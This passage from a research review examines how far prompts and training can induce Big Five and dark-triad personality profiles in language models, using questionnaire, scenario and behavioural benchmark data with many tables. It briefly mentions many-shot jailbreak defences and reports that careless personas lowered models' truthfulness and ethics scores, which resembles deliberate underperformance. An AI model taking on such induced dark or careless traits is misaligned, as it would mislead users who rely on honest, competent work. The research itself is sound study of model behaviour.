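| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.91 | 3.46 | 3.88 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 2.55 | 2.09 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 3.40 | 2.44 | 2.94 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.65 | 3.04 | 3.42 | 3.01 | 2.59 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
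| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 3.24 | 2.24 | 2.72 | 2.28 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.05 | 2.67 | 2.60 | 1.90 | 2.09 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.59 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.28 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Within each family, larger models have wider ranges. Extraversion has the widest range in eleven of the twelve models, which fits the idea that traits the developers never specified should be the easiest to move. Conscientiousness doesn't fit this idea, because its range is wider than those of neuroticism and openness in every model even though developers want a careful assistant.

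This test also gives little evidence that an agreeable default stops a model from scoring as disagreeable. When prompted for extremely low agreeableness, GPT-4o had a median score of 1.07, almost the lowest possible, though Mixtral 8x7B Instruct only got down to 2.23. However, the models answer by choosing a digit, so they can't soften a hostile character's words as they might in conversation.

Setting every trait at once shrank the range in all twelve models. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, the range for agreeableness fell from 3.04 to 1.20. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of high and low, including odd ones such as an extravert who is extremely kind, lazy, anxious and unimaginative. Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the weaker control mainly to model size, since larger models can keep track of more parts of a prompt. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Flan-PaLM 62B kept a range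 of 2.38 while the slightly larger Llama 2-Chat 70B kept 1.33, though the two had nearly equal ranges when the prompt set one trait at a time. Perhaps the Llama model responds more to whether a description is favourable overall, so that good and bad adjectives partly cancel. The mixture account from the previous section would also predict weaker control for combinations that few people have, but the published averages don't separate common combinations from rare ones.

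These figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The researchers matched their adjectives to the same 30 narrower facets that the test measures, and a psychometrician wrote adjectives for any facet that had none, so a model can more easily score well by matching vocabulary. The figures also don't measure whether the same prompts change what a model does.

### Hitting an exact level

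A model can show a wide range of trait levels even if a prompt can't set it to a chosen level within that range. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) replaced the qualifiers with numbers, using prompts that define each trait and assign it a value, such as 70 out of 100. When they raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten and kept the other four at 50, most correlations between assigned values and questionnaire scores were above 0.85. For openness on Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.49 when the prompt briefly described the traits and 0.82 when it described their narrower facets.

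Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested this kind of prompt more strictly. They drew 25 random profiles and measured how far three chat models' scores fell from the targets on a scale from 0 to 100. The root-mean-square error was 18.0 for Gemma 2 9B, 20.7 for Llama 3 8B and 25.4 for OLMo 2 13B. A model that ignored the prompt and scored 50 on every trait would have an error of 28.9. Prompting OLMo 2 therefore reduced the error by only about an eighth, although the direction was usually right.

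The same models had a much lower error, between 8.9 and 12.4, when Cho and colleagues trained a small network to convert a target profile into a learned input placed before the text. Part of that training used answers to two other Big Five questionnaires, so some of the gain may be skill at taking such tests. Even so, the chat models could evidently show finer differences than a written prompt had produced.

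High neuroticism was hard to induce in several of these studies. Cho and Cheong found that every prompting method they tried fell short of it, and they suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger. I would expect a clearer pattern if that were the main cause.

The shortfall appeared in Alpaca 7B, which was trained on example instructions and had no preference training. Flan-PaLM 8B and 62B, which were trained on instruction-style tasks such as reading comprehension, also had their lowest maximum scores on neuroticism, at 3.66 and 4.07. The commercial chat model GPT-4o reached 4.60. Model size seems to matter more than safety training here.

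### Baselines and unequal movement

The range between a model's lowest and highest scores doesn't show where the model started. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured how far prompts moved six chat models from their starting points, separately in each direction. The 32 dimensions they tested included personality traits, political views and ethical positions.

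The prompt told the model "You abide by the following principles" and listed one or more statements typical of someone high or low on a dimension. The model then had to say whether it would make various other statements about the same dimension, yes or no. From the answers the researchers estimated a probability distribution for how often the model sides with the high end. They did this with no principles (p), with principles for the high end (p₊) and with principles for the low end (p₋). They also worked out the distributions that would result if every answer went to the high end (h) or to the low end (l). The upward steerability index is

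γ₊ = [W(p, h) − W(p₊, h)] / W(h, l)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The index measures how far the prompt moved the model towards the high end, as a share of the whole scale. The downward index has the same form, with p₋ and l in place of p₊ and h. A negative value means the model moved the wrong way.

Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80 percent of the time by default, and treat the distributions as single points on a scale from 0 to 1. If a prompt raises the rate to 90 percent, the upward index is (0.2 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.1. If another prompt lowers the rate to 20 percent, the downward index is (0.8 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.6.

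This example shows both limits that Miehling and colleagues report. Many models have a skewed baseline, and some start so close to one end of the scale that they can barely move further in that direction. Phi-3 mini was nearly at the limit on openness before any steering. Most models also move further down than up. The table gives the average upward and downward shifts for the personality dimensions after a single principle. The last column adds the two shifts, which roughly gives the inducible range as a share of the scale.

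| Model | Upward | Downward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Granite 13B Chat | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Granite 7B Lab | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The index doesn't fully separate the two limits, because it divides by the length of the whole scale rather than the room left in the direction of the shift. In the example above, the upward index could never exceed 0.2. The prompts moved the model through 50 percent of the available room upward and 75 percent downward, a much smaller difference than the one between the index values of 0.1 and 0.6. The skewed baseline therefore accounts for some of the reported asymmetry.

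Moving a model down on psychopathy or narcissism makes its character more pleasant, so "down" doesn't always mean nastier. Adding more principles usually moved a model further, but Phi-3 medium sometimes moved back. The researchers wonder whether defences against many-shot jailbreaks are partly responsible, since a long list of persona statements resembles such a jailbreak.

### Did the base models fail, or did the format?

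Serapio-García and colleagues never gave their shaping test to a base model, because all six had failed the reliability check. This is only weak evidence that base models have little or no inducible range, because the prompts are hard for a base model to interpret. Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a description, then gave a biography, a statement and a request to rate how accurately the statement "describes you" from 1 to 5. A base model has to work out from the text alone that the description is an instruction, that "you" is the person in the biography, and that the next digit should be that person's rating.

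A few completed examples at the top of the prompt can make such a pattern clear. The researchers left them out because examples would bias the default personality they wanted to measure. They also say they relied on instruction-tuned models' ability to do the task without examples. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves base models without the examples that usually help them.

Several of these results look more like a format problem than a narrow range. Some of the biographies hint strongly at personality. One person is "usually very shy", and another parties hard in Atlanta's clubs. A model that could do the task but had a narrow range should still have given the second person a slightly higher extraversion score than the first. The base Llama models' answers showed almost no such pattern, which suggests the digits had little to do with the person described.

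PaLM 62B's results were stranger, with alphas from −0.55 to 0.67 even though each item was highly predictable from the others. The researchers suggest that some items drew extreme answers from nearly everyone, or that the model misread what some items were about. A bias toward particular digits could also explain it. If certain prompts made "4" more likely throughout, the items would predict one another well, but the reversed items would cancel the regular ones and lower alpha. The scores still carried some real signal, since agreeableness was related to aggression much as it is in people.

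The instruction-trained versions of PaLM received extra training, largely on tasks phrased as instructions. This training did not aim to create a friendly assistant with a settled character, but it still raised the agreement between the two Big Five tests from 0.05 to 0.87 in models of the same size. Learning to do what a prompt asks therefore seems to be enough to make the questionnaire work, even without an assistant character.

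A model that fails the reliability check can also respond to trait adjectives. Mistral 7B Instruct fell well short of the required 0.70 on every trait, but when the researchers gave it the shaping test, its scores followed the order of the targets most of the time, over a narrow range. Question format affects the results even for models that pass. Cho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between target and score when they asked OLMo 2 13B for a single digit, but only 0.65 when they phrased the items conversationally.

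Jiang and colleagues, however, used lettered options followed by "Answer:", a layout common in ordinary text, and the models without instruction training were still mostly inconsistent. But those models were small, and the items still addressed the model as "you". Base models may also really be less consistent than chat models. Each item came in a fresh prompt, so a base model with only a few lines of biography might in effect answer each one as a different person. The inconsistency would then come from having too many possible speakers rather than too few.

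Settling this would require testing a base model and the chat model made from it, each with trait instructions and with the same profiles written as text to continue, such as a first-person life story followed by a partly completed questionnaire. None of the questionnaire studies described here tests a matched pair in this way. Caron and Srivastava came closest to the second format, but their models had no chat versions to compare with. If the base model showed a wide range with the life story but none with the instruction, the failures above would be failures to follow instructions. If its range stayed narrow in both formats, that would count against the simulator account's prediction of a wide range in base models.

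## Whether an induced profile changes behaviour

If a prompt describes a character as talkative and a questionnaire item uses the same word, a high score may only reflect word matching. This problem affects most of the questionnaire experiments. A chat model's questionnaire scores could therefore range over 3 points while its behaviour stays much the same.

### Recognizing the trait behind a question

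Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, examined how much obvious wording matters in eight open chat models. The models usually identified which trait an item was about. On the 44-item BFI, their average recognition score was 0.83, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The researchers then rewrote every item to make its trait less obvious, changing "tends to be lazy", for example, to "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear".

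The trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers with the original items and 24 percent with the rewritten ones. Grouping items at random would explain about 9 percent. So obvious wording accounts for much of the consistency that other studies read as a sign of stable personality. It may also account for some of the rest, because the models still recognized many of the rewritten items.

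The models had no assigned personality in this experiment. A more direct test of the circularity objection would be to prompt a model to take on a trait and then give it the rewritten items. If the range of profiles that prompts could induce shrank a lot, word matching would be the likely reason.

### The probability of everyday replies

Song and colleagues also compared questionnaires with a second measure that contains few trait words. It uses 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short personality and values questionnaires. A reply counts as agreeable if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or more with their agreeableness scores.

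The researchers gave the model a query followed by one of the replies, rather than having it write its own, and added up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. To get an agreeableness score, they averaged these sums over the agreeable replies to each query, and then over queries. Suppose one query has two agreeable replies with log-probabilities of −80 and −100, and another has one at −60. The first query averages −90, so the agreeableness score is (−90 − 60) / 2 = −75. The researchers scored all five traits this way and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from a questionnaire.

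The 44-item BFI and a 10-item version of it agreed well with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, but they correlated only weakly with the reply measure, at 0.26 and 0.11. In people the two kinds of measure are related, since participants identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles.

The reply measure is noisy, though. Each reply had only about 46 ratings, so even if no reply were related to personality, roughly 55 of the 2,600 reply-trait pairs would reach a correlation of 0.30 by chance, compared with the 228 that did. Long replies also have lower total probabilities than short ones, although the disagreement with questionnaires remained after the researchers corrected for length. A low correlation with this measure is a reason to distrust questionnaires, but it doesn't show that models lack stable tendencies.

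Song and colleagues then gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as "You are 80 years old or older", and measured values such as security and tradition. They compared the changes with real differences between groups in a European survey of 37,398 people, using a similarity score that is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was 0.60 and 0.47 on two values questionnaires, and −0.03 on the reply measure.

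That average combines positive and negative similarities. On the reply measure, similarity was −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one, and −0.69 for the right-wing persona and 0.65 for the left-wing one. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so we would expect these numbers if both personas pushed the model the same way. Adding any persona may have changed the replies more than the choice of persona did. This would be a serious problem for persona prompting if it also applied to explicit trait instructions, which the experiment didn't include.

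### The same comparison in base and chat models

An appendix to the study compares four chat models with their base models, which few questionnaire studies do. Both models in a pair received the same questionnaire prompts without a chat template, and the researchers scored the probabilities of the numbered answers. The table shows how well the Big Five ranking from the BFI agreed with the ranking from the reply measure.

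| Model pair | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.275 |

The whole drop in agreement comes from the two Gemma pairs, and each correlation compares just five ranks, so the drop is weak evidence that chat training makes a model's self-description less honest. For the ten values, which give more ranks to compare, average agreement hardly changed (0.318 in base models and 0.339 in chat models).

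Chat training raised BFI agreeableness in all four pairs, by 0.56 points on average. Across agreeableness and two values that concern the welfare of others, questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores on the reply measure rose in seven and fell in five. Training changed the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but those changes were almost unrelated to the changes on the values questionnaire. A questionnaire can therefore miss or exaggerate a real effect of post-training.

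These results also bear on whether base models can take a personality test. The trait behind an item explained 38 percent of the variation in the base models' BFI answers and 36 percent in the chat models', so by this measure the base models' answers were far from random, unlike those of the base models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested. This measure compares items within a single model, whereas theirs tests whether answers change together across biographies. Still, the base models did about as well as the chat models when they had no description to follow, which fits the view that the earlier failures were partly failures of format. None of the four pairs received personas, so the comparison doesn't measure the inducible range of either kind of model.

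### Preferring one end of the scale

A model can also produce a systematic profile by favouring high or low numbers, without responding to the content of the items. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated this response bias from the trait in 56 chat models. They used the 300-item IPIP-NEO and compared the models with 20,993 people.

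The method relies on reversed items. Let θ be the trait level on a scale from 1 to 5, and b the bias toward high answers. Regular items then average θ + b. Reversed items average 6 − θ + b, because a higher trait level lowers the answer while the bias still raises it. If a model averages 4.0 on the regular extraversion items and 3.6 on the reversed ones, its trait level is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) / 2 = 3.2 and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6) / 2 − 3 = 0.8. The bias therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 1 point by which the model's regular-item average exceeds the scale's midpoint of 3.

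People who score high on regular items tend to score low on reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Across the 56 models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias explained 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones, and the ten proprietary models did better but were still biased.

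This undermines most comparisons of default personality between chat models, but it affects the inducible ranges much less. After the scorer flips the reversed items, they average θ − b, so if a fraction r of the items is reversed, the trait score is θ + (1 − 2r)b. On the IPIP-NEO, r is between 0.4 and 0.6 for every trait, and b is between −2 and 2. Bias can therefore move a score by at most 0.4 in either direction, which would produce a range of 0.8. GPT-4o's average range was 3.54. Mistral 7B Instruct's was 0.78, which could be largely bias.

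Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, reached a similar conclusion about differences between models using a larger sample. Across 244 models from 49 families, these differences accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in Big Five scores. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. As in the smaller studies, instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base models on socially desirable traits. A chat model's default questionnaire profile therefore seems to reflect mostly one general factor, something like social desirability. A prompt might still separate the traits, but researchers would need to check all five scores to know whether it does.

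### Unstable answers

Even a score that reflects a trait is of little use if it changes whenever the questions are reordered. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this with PERSIST, a framework that collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models. They used the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most experiments the models always output their most probable token, so random sampling could not explain the differences.

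Reordering the questions alone changed the answers. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on individual questions. Step-by-step reasoning usually made answers vary more from run to run, even though it raised the models' confidence in each answer. Replacing items that make little sense for software, such as changing "is depressed, blue" to "focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before.

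Personas still had clear effects. The Buddhist monk and teacher personas lowered the undesirable traits, while clinical personas, such as an antisocial one, raised them and lowered the desirable traits. The monk persona also made answers more consistent, while the schizophrenia persona made them less consistent.

An instability of 0.3 matters a lot when two models differ by 0.2, but much less when a prompt moves a trait by 3 points. The 0.3 is also for single questions, and the average of nine questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.1 if their errors were independent. They may not be, because the models saw their earlier answers, and one odd answer could influence the next.

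### Traits in dialogue

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* examines personality in conversation rather than self-description. GPT-5.2 held ten-turn dialogues as a chat partner or as a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. The prompt either named no trait or set one Big Five trait high, and some prompts also asked for an emotional or rational style. The study generated 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the speaker's personality from 1 to 5.

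The next table shows roughly what share of the variation in the English ratings came from each of the three parts of the prompt. The rest came from combinations of those parts and from chance.

| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
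| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Asking GPT-5.2 for a rational or emotional style changed how conscientious and agreeable it seemed much more than asking for those traits directly. This may be partly because it already seemed high in both by default. The experiment never asked for a low level of any trait, and a prompt for a careless or unkind speaker might well have had a large effect.

Several questionnaire studies found high neuroticism hard to induce. In casual chat, however, the neurotic version of GPT-5.2 received the maximum rating in every style. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in those studies, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they make it doubtful that chat training generally prevents anxious characters.

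Ratings of dialogue can also be partly circular. A model told that it is anxious may state that it is anxious, and a judge can base its rating on that statement. Two judge models' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, perhaps partly because anxiety is easier to state outright. The researchers did not check the ratings against human judges.

### Traits and unrelated tests

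Multiple-choice tests of knowledge and ethics give a model less opportunity to match words in its prompt to words in the question, because a chemistry question, for example, has nothing to do with being messy. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) put trait descriptions in the system prompts of five chat models and gave them such tests. The description for low conscientiousness listed ten adjectives, including "extremely messy" and "extremely negligent".

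Prompting with a description of a careless character lowered scores on a broad knowledge test and on tests of truthfulness and ethics. In GPT-4.1, trait prompts affected both general ability and safety scores, while in some of the other models they changed safety scores but had little effect on general knowledge. The careless character's extra wrong answers are good evidence that the profile affects more than how the model describes itself.

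Not all of these results show a loss of safety. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a lower score means that the model gave fewer correct answers to dangerous questions. The prompt may also work as a request to do the task badly. This matters little for persona prompting, since doing tasks badly is part of being careless, but it makes it unclear whether the model would also be careless about things that nobody tests.

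### Training and prompting compared

Researchers can also change a profile by training. BIG5-CHAT (Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training with prompting on Big Five alignment and reasoning performance. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to decisions. They used DPO to train four small chat models towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), two poles from the Myers-Briggs personality test. They also prompted the original models towards the same poles.

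On a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, prompting had a larger effect than training in all three models with results for both. In one of them, 63 percent of the original answers were on the Feeling side. Training towards Thinking reduced this to 39 percent, and a Thinking prompt reduced it to 9 percent.

The order was different in a task where the model chose between machines with many or few past results. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 74.3 percent of the time. A Thinking prompt raised this to 78.6 percent, and Thinking training raised it to 84.2 percent. If the questionnaire were a good guide to behaviour, the prompt should have changed the choices more than the training did. This is one model on one task, but it is the kind of mismatch to expect if the circularity objection is right.

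Liu and colleagues stress that trained tendencies persist despite contrary instructions. The Feeling version of the same model chose the less-tested machine 31.3 percent of the time. Adding a Thinking prompt raised this to 66.3 percent, which was still below the original model's rate but reversed about four fifths of the effect of training. So prompts can have large effects on choices, at least when they oppose a trained tendency.

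### Current models acting in character

The broadest test of behaviour is *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, mostly interests and habits. It gave 20 versions of current chat models a personal profile with hundreds of details, then an everyday errand. The profile includes the trait being tested, but the errand never mentions it. For instance, a vegan persona has to choose meals in a survey, resist a chatbot that keeps suggesting fish, and order food through a restaurant website and a desktop app. In most tasks, a program checks what the model chose.

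The Big Five tasks are a small part of it. The table gives the percentage that models passed, with the median over 19 of the 20 versions.

| Kind of task | Median | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 64.3 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Chat | 78.6 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 71.4 |
| Website | 76.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Desktop app | 71.9 | 87.5 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

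The survey row is the lowest for the median model, but it would be the highest if models only acted out their profiles when answering questions about themselves. The gap is weak evidence, because the percentages imply only about 14 Big Five tasks each for survey and chat, so a single task changes a score by about 7 points. A more informative result is that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, did as well as GPT-6 Astra on the survey and much worse in the app.

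Across all traits together, surveys are again a weak guide to behaviour. On 140 errands that existed in all four forms, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7 percent of the surveys but passed only 37.9 percent of the errands in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.3 percent in all four. Strong models can also use an interface correctly but fail to follow their assigned persona. When setting up a phone for someone sceptical of social media, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both installed photo-sharing and public feed apps.

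These pass rates don't measure the range of behaviour that personas can induce. Huang and colleagues report no run without a persona, and a helpful assistant given no profile would probably pass many tasks meant for an agreeable or careful person. A better comparison would give the same task to an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one and no persona, then count how often the choice changes. The benchmark also includes no base models.

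### The range without questionnaires

Even without questionnaires, the evidence still supports the claim that prompts can change a chat model's personality more than nominally. Trait instructions alter how GPT-5.2 comes across in conversation and how it scores on tests that share no trait words with the prompt. Current models also act on Big Five details in their prompts when carrying out errands that don't mention them, although the size of this effect is uncertain because there is no baseline.

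The evidence for the size of the range is much weaker. A questionnaire range of 3.5 out of 4 can't be mostly response bias, but it may contain a lot of word matching, and none of the behavioural studies measures the same trait at both its lowest and highest levels on one scale. The dialogue study tested only high levels. Fitz and colleagues also tested low levels, but they measured accuracy on a knowledge test, which isn't a measure of conscientiousness. It is reasonable to expect behavioural ranges to be narrower than questionnaire ranges, particularly for small models, but these studies don't establish how much narrower.

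Questionnaire rankings of how easily traits can be changed are also an unreliable guide to dialogue. Conscientiousness had a wide range on questionnaires but responded weakly in dialogue to the instruction targeting it, while neuroticism was one of the harder traits to raise on questionnaires and the easiest in dialogue. Some of this difference arises because the questionnaire results measure a trait's full range and the dialogue results measure only increases from the default. Behavioural evidence is therefore most needed for low agreeableness and low conscientiousness.

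Almost all the evidence for chat models' apparent advantage over base models comes from questionnaires. Chat models are clearly better at answering these in character when an instruction describes the character, but this doesn't establish whether they can also behave in a wider range of ways.

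## Dark-triad and Big Five choices in everyday scenarios

In a scenario test, a model chooses what to do in a concrete situation, so the test can measure both ends of a trait on one scale without relying on the model's description of itself. Lee and colleagues released one such test, TRAIT, in 2024 and published the final version in 2025. It has 8,000 multiple-choice scenarios, 1,000 for each of the Big Five and dark-triad traits. The researchers tested base and chat models with it but gave personas only to the chat models.

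### From 71 questionnaire items to 8,000 scenarios

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the 71 statements of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 short personality descriptions. For each description, they drew 20 everyday events from a large database of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant events, turned each into a situation with a question, and wrote four possible answers, two that suit a person high in the trait and two that suit a person low in it.

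For example, the BFI statement about being outgoing and sociable led to a description of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones. In one resulting scenario, a person who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do.

| Option | Level of extraversion |
|---|---|
| Start walking alone | Low |
| Keep the walks social | High |
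| Take up a quiet, solitary hobby | Low |
| Invite a new friend to a mindfulness class | High |

To score an answer, the researchers compare the probabilities of the four option letters. They do this twice, swapping the positions of the high and low options the second time, and average the results. The trait score is the percentage of scenarios in which a high option is the most probable, so picking at random gives a score of about 50.

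Two psychology graduate students sorted the options of 200 TRAIT items into high and low expressions of a trait with 97.5 percent accuracy. The options therefore express the traits, but a chat model with a persona prompt can probably tell which are high and which are low too. Matching words is harder on TRAIT than on a questionnaire because TRAIT's options describe actions, but the test still can't rule out that a model just picks whichever option fits its instructions.

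Two of the three prompt wordings ask which option the model would suggest, so TRAIT mostly measures advice. This probably explains why models rarely refuse to answer. Models typically refuse questionnaire items on the grounds that they have no personal experiences, which doesn't apply to a request for advice. The table shows average refusal rates for eight post-trained models.

| Test | Refused when answering freely | Refused in multiple choice |
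|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9% | 30.8% |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5% | 28.1% |
| Short Dark Triad | 45.7% | 27.7% |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| TRAIT, dark triad | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Measuring advice also makes some scores harder to interpret. In one extraversion scenario, someone is invited to an exclusive show the night before a crucial deadline. GPT-4 recommended staying home to work, which counts as low extraversion, but a very sociable friend might give the same advice.

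### Default profiles

Without a persona, five chat models averaged 9.3 on the dark triad and four base models averaged 27.0. The chat models scored higher than the base models on agreeableness (78.3 vs. 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 vs. 81.7), and lower on extraversion (32.8 vs. 46.9) and openness (56.3 vs. 67.8).

These two groups are poorly matched. The chat group includes GPT-4 and a Claude model, which have no public base versions, and the base group includes Llama 2 7B and the very small Gemma 2B, whose chat versions are missing from the chat group. Lee and colleagues also published scores for individual models, which allow a comparison of five base models with their chat versions. The Mistral pair is approximate because its chat model comes from a later release than its base model.

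| Model pair | Dark triad, base | Dark triad, chat | Agreeableness, base | Agreeableness, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 54.8 | 29.0 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3 | 23.6 | 53.2 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 40.6 | 24.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.4 | 13.6 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.0 | 11.7 | 73.8 | 72.4 |

The dark-triad score was lower for the chat model than for the base model in every pair, but the large drops all start near 50, the score for random picking. OLMo 7B scored between 40 and 61 on all eight traits, so it probably didn't understand most of the questions. Post-training may have made such models look kinder mainly by teaching them to answer the questions. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B could evidently do the task as base models, and their scores changed much less. The gap between 27.0 for base models and 9.3 for chat models therefore exaggerates how much darker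 base models are.

The Tulu 2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 2, show when the change happens. The scores below are averages over the three prompt wordings.

| Trait | Llama 2 7B (base) | Tulu 2 after SFT | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 42.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| Narcissism | 42.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Psychopathy | 48.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Agreeableness | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
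| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Neuroticism | 33.9 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| Openness | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 |

Nearly all the change happened during SFT. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to label the traits in the training data. The SFT data contained more text high in agreeableness than low, and more text low in extraversion than high. For seven of the eight traits, the more common level in the data matched the direction in which the score changed. In the DPO data, the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in personality, so DPO provided little training signal about it.

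This may not hold for other models. Zephyr, another chat model, was trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. SFT raised its neuroticism score only from 18.2 to 23.1, and DPO then raised it to 40.0. Evidence from inside Olmo 3 also suggests that DPO is the stage that suppresses dark characters.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reduced the problem of base models that can't take the test by including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions before post-training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave TRAIT to both the base models and the chat models made from them. Post-training generally lowered the dark-triad scores, although psychopathy scores depended heavily on the prompt and one base model stayed near chance. Post-training also removed most of the differences that came from adding documents about well-behaved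 or badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data.

Self-reports differ from TRAIT results on openness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), instruction-trained models described themselves as about 1.5 standard deviations more open and one standard deviation less neurotic than base models. On TRAIT, chat models were less open in three of the five pairs and more neurotic in four. TRAIT's focus on advice may explain the difference, since a cautious adviser tends to recommend the familiar option and worry about what could go wrong. A model can also describe itself as curious and calm but still give timid advice.

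### Profiles set by prompts

Lee and colleagues next told four chat models to be high or low in each trait and included an explanation of the trait. If H is the score under the high prompt and L the score under the low prompt, the success scores are H and 100 − L. Their average is

(H + 100 − L) / 2 = 50 + (H − L) / 2

A model that ignored every persona would average exactly 50. The formula also converts success into inducible range (H − L), so the mean success score of 85.2 corresponds to an average range of about 70 points out of 100.

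The table gives L and H for each model and trait, averaged over three prompt wordings.

| Trait | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.9 to 94.4 | 26.8 to 94.2 | 6.6 to 77.8 | 53.6 to 89.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 6.1 to 99.1 | 31.3 to 98.4 | 33.9 to 94.5 | 46.9 to 81.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.2 to 95.7 | 14.0 to 92.1 | 3.5 to 77.4 | 33.0 to 87.5 |
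| Agreeableness | 0.1 to 97.8 | 7.2 to 89.0 | 11.2 to 86.6 | 35.3 to 83.9 |
| Neuroticism | 3.2 to 85.6 | 30.9 to 84.6 | 14.6 to 62.4 | 10.7 to 58.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.7 to 98.8 | 9.1 to 97.4 | 7.5 to 76.4 | 29.5 to 77.1 |
| Narcissism | 2.2 to 99.4 | 5.1 to 95.6 | 3.1 to 72.4 | 19.8 to 74.6 |
| Psychopathy | 0.0 to 72.3 | 11.7 to 98.9 | 2.1 to 76.2 | 22.0 to 72.2 |
| Mean success | 95.2 | 88.3 | 83.8 | 73.3 |

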